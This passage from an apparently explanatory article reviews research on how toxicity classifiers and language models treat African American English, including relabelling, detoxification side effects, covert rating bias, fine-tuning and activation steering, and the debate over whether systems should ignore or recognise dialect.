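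One method trains the main classifier alongside a second model whose only input is a tweet's estimated dialect. The second model accounts for whatever dialect can predict, so the main classifier gains less by learning it too. The researchers discard the second model after training. Another method trains only on the one-third of tweets whose labels were hardest for a model to learn, because easily learned labels are more likely to depend on superficial clues.

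To relabel the data, the researchers used GPT-3 to rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If annotators had labelled a tweet toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, the researchers changed the label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets. They also ran every classifier on 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race.

| Method | False positive rate, AAE | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors |
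|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Dialect-only partner | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Training on the hardest third of the examples lowered the false positive rate for AAE but left the gap between authors almost unchanged, at 5.3 points instead of 5.4. Relabelling cut that gap to 3.7 points. It also lowered the F1 score from 92.3 to 91.6, but the test labels came from the same annotators, so some of this drop may be disagreement with bad labels.

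The relabelling was crude. GPT-3 correctly turned "yo ass" into "you" in a tweet about forgetting to reply to someone, but a translation can also remove a real insult. When Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of the new labels, they agreed with 84% of them on average. At that rate, about 150 of the 954 changed labels would be wrong. They advise against using the method in practice and recommend having AAE speakers or experts label the tweets.

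### Detoxified models and AAE

Faulty toxicity labels can also damage a model that generates text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods for reducing toxic output to GPT-2. The simplest trained the model further on harmless comments. Two others changed its word choices as it generated text, one using a toxicity classifier and the other, called GeDi, using a second language model. The fourth generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic one. All four methods relied on comments that Jigsaw had released with toxicity labels.

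Every method reduced toxicity. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted text, using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a higher figure means worse prediction. They compared harmless tweets in AAE with white-aligned versions of them. Untreated GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on the AAE tweets. With GeDi, a method whose strength can be adjusted, the ratio was almost 400 at a strong setting. Few developers would use a setting that damages a model so much, but the ratio rose as the strength increased.

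Crowdworkers then compared continuations from the treated models with those from ordinary GPT-2, for 50 prompts in each dialect. The treated models did worse on topic, fluency and style after AAE prompts. The workers preferred GeDi for staying on topic half as often after AAE prompts as after white-aligned ones. When one AAE prompt described confronting a man who had disrespected a woman, GeDi's continuation changed the subject to an "unlimited number of vistors".

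Xu and colleagues explain that the labels associate AAE with toxicity, so pushing a model away from toxic text also pushes it away from the dialect. The model they tested, GPT-2, produced less abusive text for everyone but worked less well for AAE speakers. GPT-2 is now very old, and developers of current chatbots rely more on preference training, which made little difference to covert bias when GPT-3 was compared with GPT-3.5.

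### The same tweet, side by side

Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove covert bias more directly, by training a model to rate the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet equally. They first measured the bias with the 2,019 pairs of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues had used. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a model the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, which formed six pairs of opposites, such as polite and rude, or determined and lazy. Each model rated every tweet five times, and the researchers kept the most common answer. In one condition the model was given a single tweet, and in the other it was given both versions together.

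For each trait, they calculated an effect size:

d = mean of (SAE rating − AAE rating) / standard deviation of those differences

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the models rated tweets one at a time, they gave the SAE versions higher ratings on good traits and lower ratings on bad ones. The gap was largest for traits such as "articulate", where d was between 0.59 and 0.69, and smallest for "determined", where it was below 0.2.

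Most gaps grew when researchers showed the models both versions together. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 52% on average, and the number of traits with an effect above 0.5 went from eight to eleven. GPT-4.0-mini and Llama 3.1 8B also showed larger gaps on most traits, but the other Llama versions they tested did not consistently.

This is worrying for tools that rank applicants, because ranking involves comparison. But real applicants seldom write the same message in two dialects. When two texts have the same meaning, they differ only in wording, and a model asked to rate both may give the wording more weight than it would among ordinary applications. Informality may also explain part of the gap for "articulate" and "sophisticated", though hardly for "lazy".

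#### Naming a dialect and naming a race

In another version of the test, the prompt stated whether each tweet was in AAE or SAE. Kondapally and colleagues report that this increased bias. They contrast this result with the earlier work, in which GPT-4 described Black people very positively when the prompt named them.

The two results are compatible. Hofmann and colleagues gave the model only the name of a race to judge. Kondapally and colleagues named a way of writing, as in the German study, and also included the tweet in the prompt, so the label drew attention to the dialect cues in the text. Preference training may not discourage a low rating for "articulate", since such a rating is a criticism of the writing rather than an insult to a race.

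The effect of the label also depended on how the tweets were presented. When tweets appeared one at a time, naming the dialect slightly reduced the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. The clear increases in bias occurred when tweets appeared side by side, in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. A test that used the same tweets in every prompt, but named the writer's race in some and the dialect in others, would show how much of the difference comes from the label itself.

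#### Training for equal scores

To reduce the bias, the researchers recorded the rating that Llama 3.1 8B gave each SAE tweet on its own. They then fine-tuned the model to give that rating to both versions. If the SAE tweet had received a 4 for politeness and the AAE version a 2, the target for both was 4.

When tweets were shown one at a time, d fell for about half of the traits and rose for the others. Kondapally and colleagues give conflicting lists of which traits improved. In the side-by-side test, which the training had not covered, four gaps narrowed and eight widened. Instructing the model to be fair worked better in some cases, but the results varied with the wording.

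Some of the widening may come from the measure. Suppose the average difference between the two versions is 0.3 points before training, with a standard deviation of 1.0, so d is 0.3. If training cuts the average difference to 0.15 and the standard deviation to 0.3, d rises to 0.5 even though the gap has halved. Training for equal scores should make the differences more uniform, so an increase in d alone does not prove that the model became more biased. Repeat experiments should also report the average gap in points. The researchers measured only ratings, so their results do not show whether the fine-tuned model would make fairer decisions about applicants or posts.

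### Steering a model towards AAE

Some bias appears in what a model writes. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, posted in July 2026, tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on 17,479 tweets in AAE and their SAE translations. The researchers split each tweet into an opening and a continuation, and compared the probabilities a model assigned to the continuation in each dialect.

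In all six models, the preference for SAE was strongest in tweets with features such as negative concord ("ain't nobody"). Habitual "be" and nonstandard auxiliaries had weaker effects. The researchers compared tweets that contained a feature with tweets that did not, so other differences between the tweets may have contributed.

They then tried activation steering, which alters a model's hidden states while it runs. It leaves the model's trained weights unchanged. The procedure has four steps:

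1. Feed the model 7,000 openings in both dialects. At each layer of the network, subtract the hidden state for SAE from the one for AAE, average the differences, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the layer's dialect direction.
2. Find the layers that matter. Add random noise to the AAE features in 1,200 sentences, then restore the original hidden state at one layer at a time. Keep the four layers where this does most to make the model favour an AAE continuation after AAE text.
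3. Whenever the model runs, add a small amount of the dialect direction to the hidden states in those four layers, with more in the layers that mattered most.
4. Try several strengths on 1,000 other pairs, choose one that reduces the bias without spoiling the model's SAE, and test it once on 2,000 new pairs.

The third step follows the formula

new hidden state = old hidden state + β × w × v

where v is the layer's direction, w is its share of the total push, and β is the overall strength. For example, if a layer's average difference is (3, 4), its length is 5 and v is (0.6, 0.8). With β at 0.6 and w at 0.5, the method adds 0.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.18, 0.24) to every hidden state in that layer.

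The researchers compared steering to two alternatives, prompting with four worked examples and fine-tuning on continuations in the matching dialect. The table shows how often each model chose the AAE continuation after an AAE opening.

| Model | Unchanged | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
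| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 43.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9% | 48.4% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering did best in every model. All the methods were tested on the same 2,000 pairs, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the percentages. In the audit of the full collection, unchanged Gemma 3 had picked AAE more often than steered Gemma 3 did here, and the researchers found that the scores shift a lot depending on where they cut the tweets.

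Steering also made the models more consistent across dialects when they judged whether tweets were positive, negative or neutral. The share of tweet pairs that got the same answer in both dialects rose from 74% to 86% for Phi-4 and from 51% to 65% for Llama. These figures don't measure accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer for both versions.

The side effects were small in five of the models, whose perplexity on SAE rose by less than 5%, but Phi-3's rose by 19%. Scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic barely changed. Greater strength would have had larger side effects. At the highest setting, Phi-4 chose the SAE continuation after an SAE opening only 68% of the time, down from 89%.

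Three native speakers of AAE compared steered and ordinary continuations of 200 posts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the writer's dialect in 73% of cases and the ordinary one in 10%. They found exaggerated AAE in 5% of the steered continuations and 35% of the ordinary ones, so steering produced more AAE with less caricature. The three speakers belonged to the research team, so a repeat with outside judges would be more convincing.

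None of these tests measured which traits a steered model associates with the writer. The dialect direction is an average of everything that differs between the model's responses to AAE and SAE. If those differences include an association with rudeness, adding the direction could strengthen that association. Matched guise probing on a steered model would show whether it does.

### Should a system ignore dialect or recognise it?

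Xia and colleagues wanted a classifier that could not tell AAE from other English. Steering has the opposite goal, which is to make a model respond to AAE with more AAE.

The argument for ignoring dialect is that a message should be treated the same way whichever dialect it is written in. A system that follows this rule does not need to infer who is writing, which avoids errors such as classifying "Smh" as 90% AAE. It is also easy to audit, since testers can change the dialect and check that the result stays the same.

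Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that equal treatment is often the wrong standard. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating groups identically. In one of their counterexamples, US law may require a shop that bans headwear at work to make an exception for an applicant's hijab, but not for a baseball cap. A model that ignores religion will get this wrong.

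Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions, half of which require a model to distinguish between groups and half of which do not. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that a model answers correctly, so a model that always treats groups alike scores 0, and random guessing scores about a third. A second measure, contextual awareness, falls when a model makes distinctions where it should not. The researchers tested ten models and found that existing methods for reducing bias could make them worse at recognising differences that matter. The questions concern named groups, so applying the argument to dialect is an inference, but it seems a fair one because a reader who doesn't know AAE will misread "she be drunk".

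Two moderation systems have used dialect recognition. In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) ran a dialect detector on every post that a general classifier had flagged. If the post seemed to be in AAE, a second classifier, trained on AAE tweets, made the final decision. On the Founta collection, the false positive rate for AAE fell from 22.9% to 18.3% with no loss of overall accuracy. But the test set held only about 17 harmless AAE tweets, so the average improvement over ten runs was less than one tweet per run.

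In *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024) trained one model to detect both AAE and several kinds of biased language. This is nearly the reverse of adversarial training, since it trains the encoder to represent the dialect. They report fairer results for AAE and some benefit for other texts, though a classifier supplied the dialect labels. If both hiding dialect and teaching it can reduce unfairness, the harm probably comes less from the presence of dialect information in a model than from what the model infers from it.

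#### A greeting, a reclaimed word and a request

Recognizing AAE and treating dialects equally both require a moderation tool to leave up a harmless greeting such as "How y'all doin? I ain't seen nobody all week," just as it would leave up "How are you all? I haven't seen anyone all week." A tool that can't interpret AAE may treat the unfamiliar wording as a bad sign, so in this case it has to recognize the dialect in order to treat the two greetings equally.

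Reclaimed slurs are harder for both testers and tools. Suppose someone greets a friend with the n-word. A tester checking for equal treatment needs an SAE version of the greeting, but when Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to translate, it replaced the word with "guy", which removes the word in dispute. A tool that ignores dialect must either allow the word for everyone, including people who use it as an insult, or remove it for everyone, which mainly affects Black users.

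Recognising AAE does not solve the problem either, because dialect does not reliably identify the speaker and outsiders can imitate it. The system that Halevy and colleagues built still flagged some friendly uses of the n-word. It also cleared a post telling a Haitian to kill himself, because the dialect detector had misclassified the post as AAE. Judging such posts requires knowing how the speaker and the listener are related, which the post alone may not reveal. A human moderator who can see the conversation has a better chance of working this out.

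The third case is a gardener who asks a chatbot to explain in AAE why her tomatoes "be dying". Here, ignoring dialect would mean ignoring her request. A model whose developers had erased AAE could not do what she asked, and a model detoxified as GPT-2 was might drift off topic. Equal treatment still means that her advice should be as good as what a neighbour would get by asking the same question in SAE.

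The right default is less obvious if she writes in AAE and doesn't say how the chatbot should reply. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found corrections of their language hurtful and wanted to choose when a model uses AAE. That suggests the default should depend on the task. A model finishing her post should keep to her dialect, because the words will appear under her name, while a chatbot answering her can use its ordinary English until she asks for something else.
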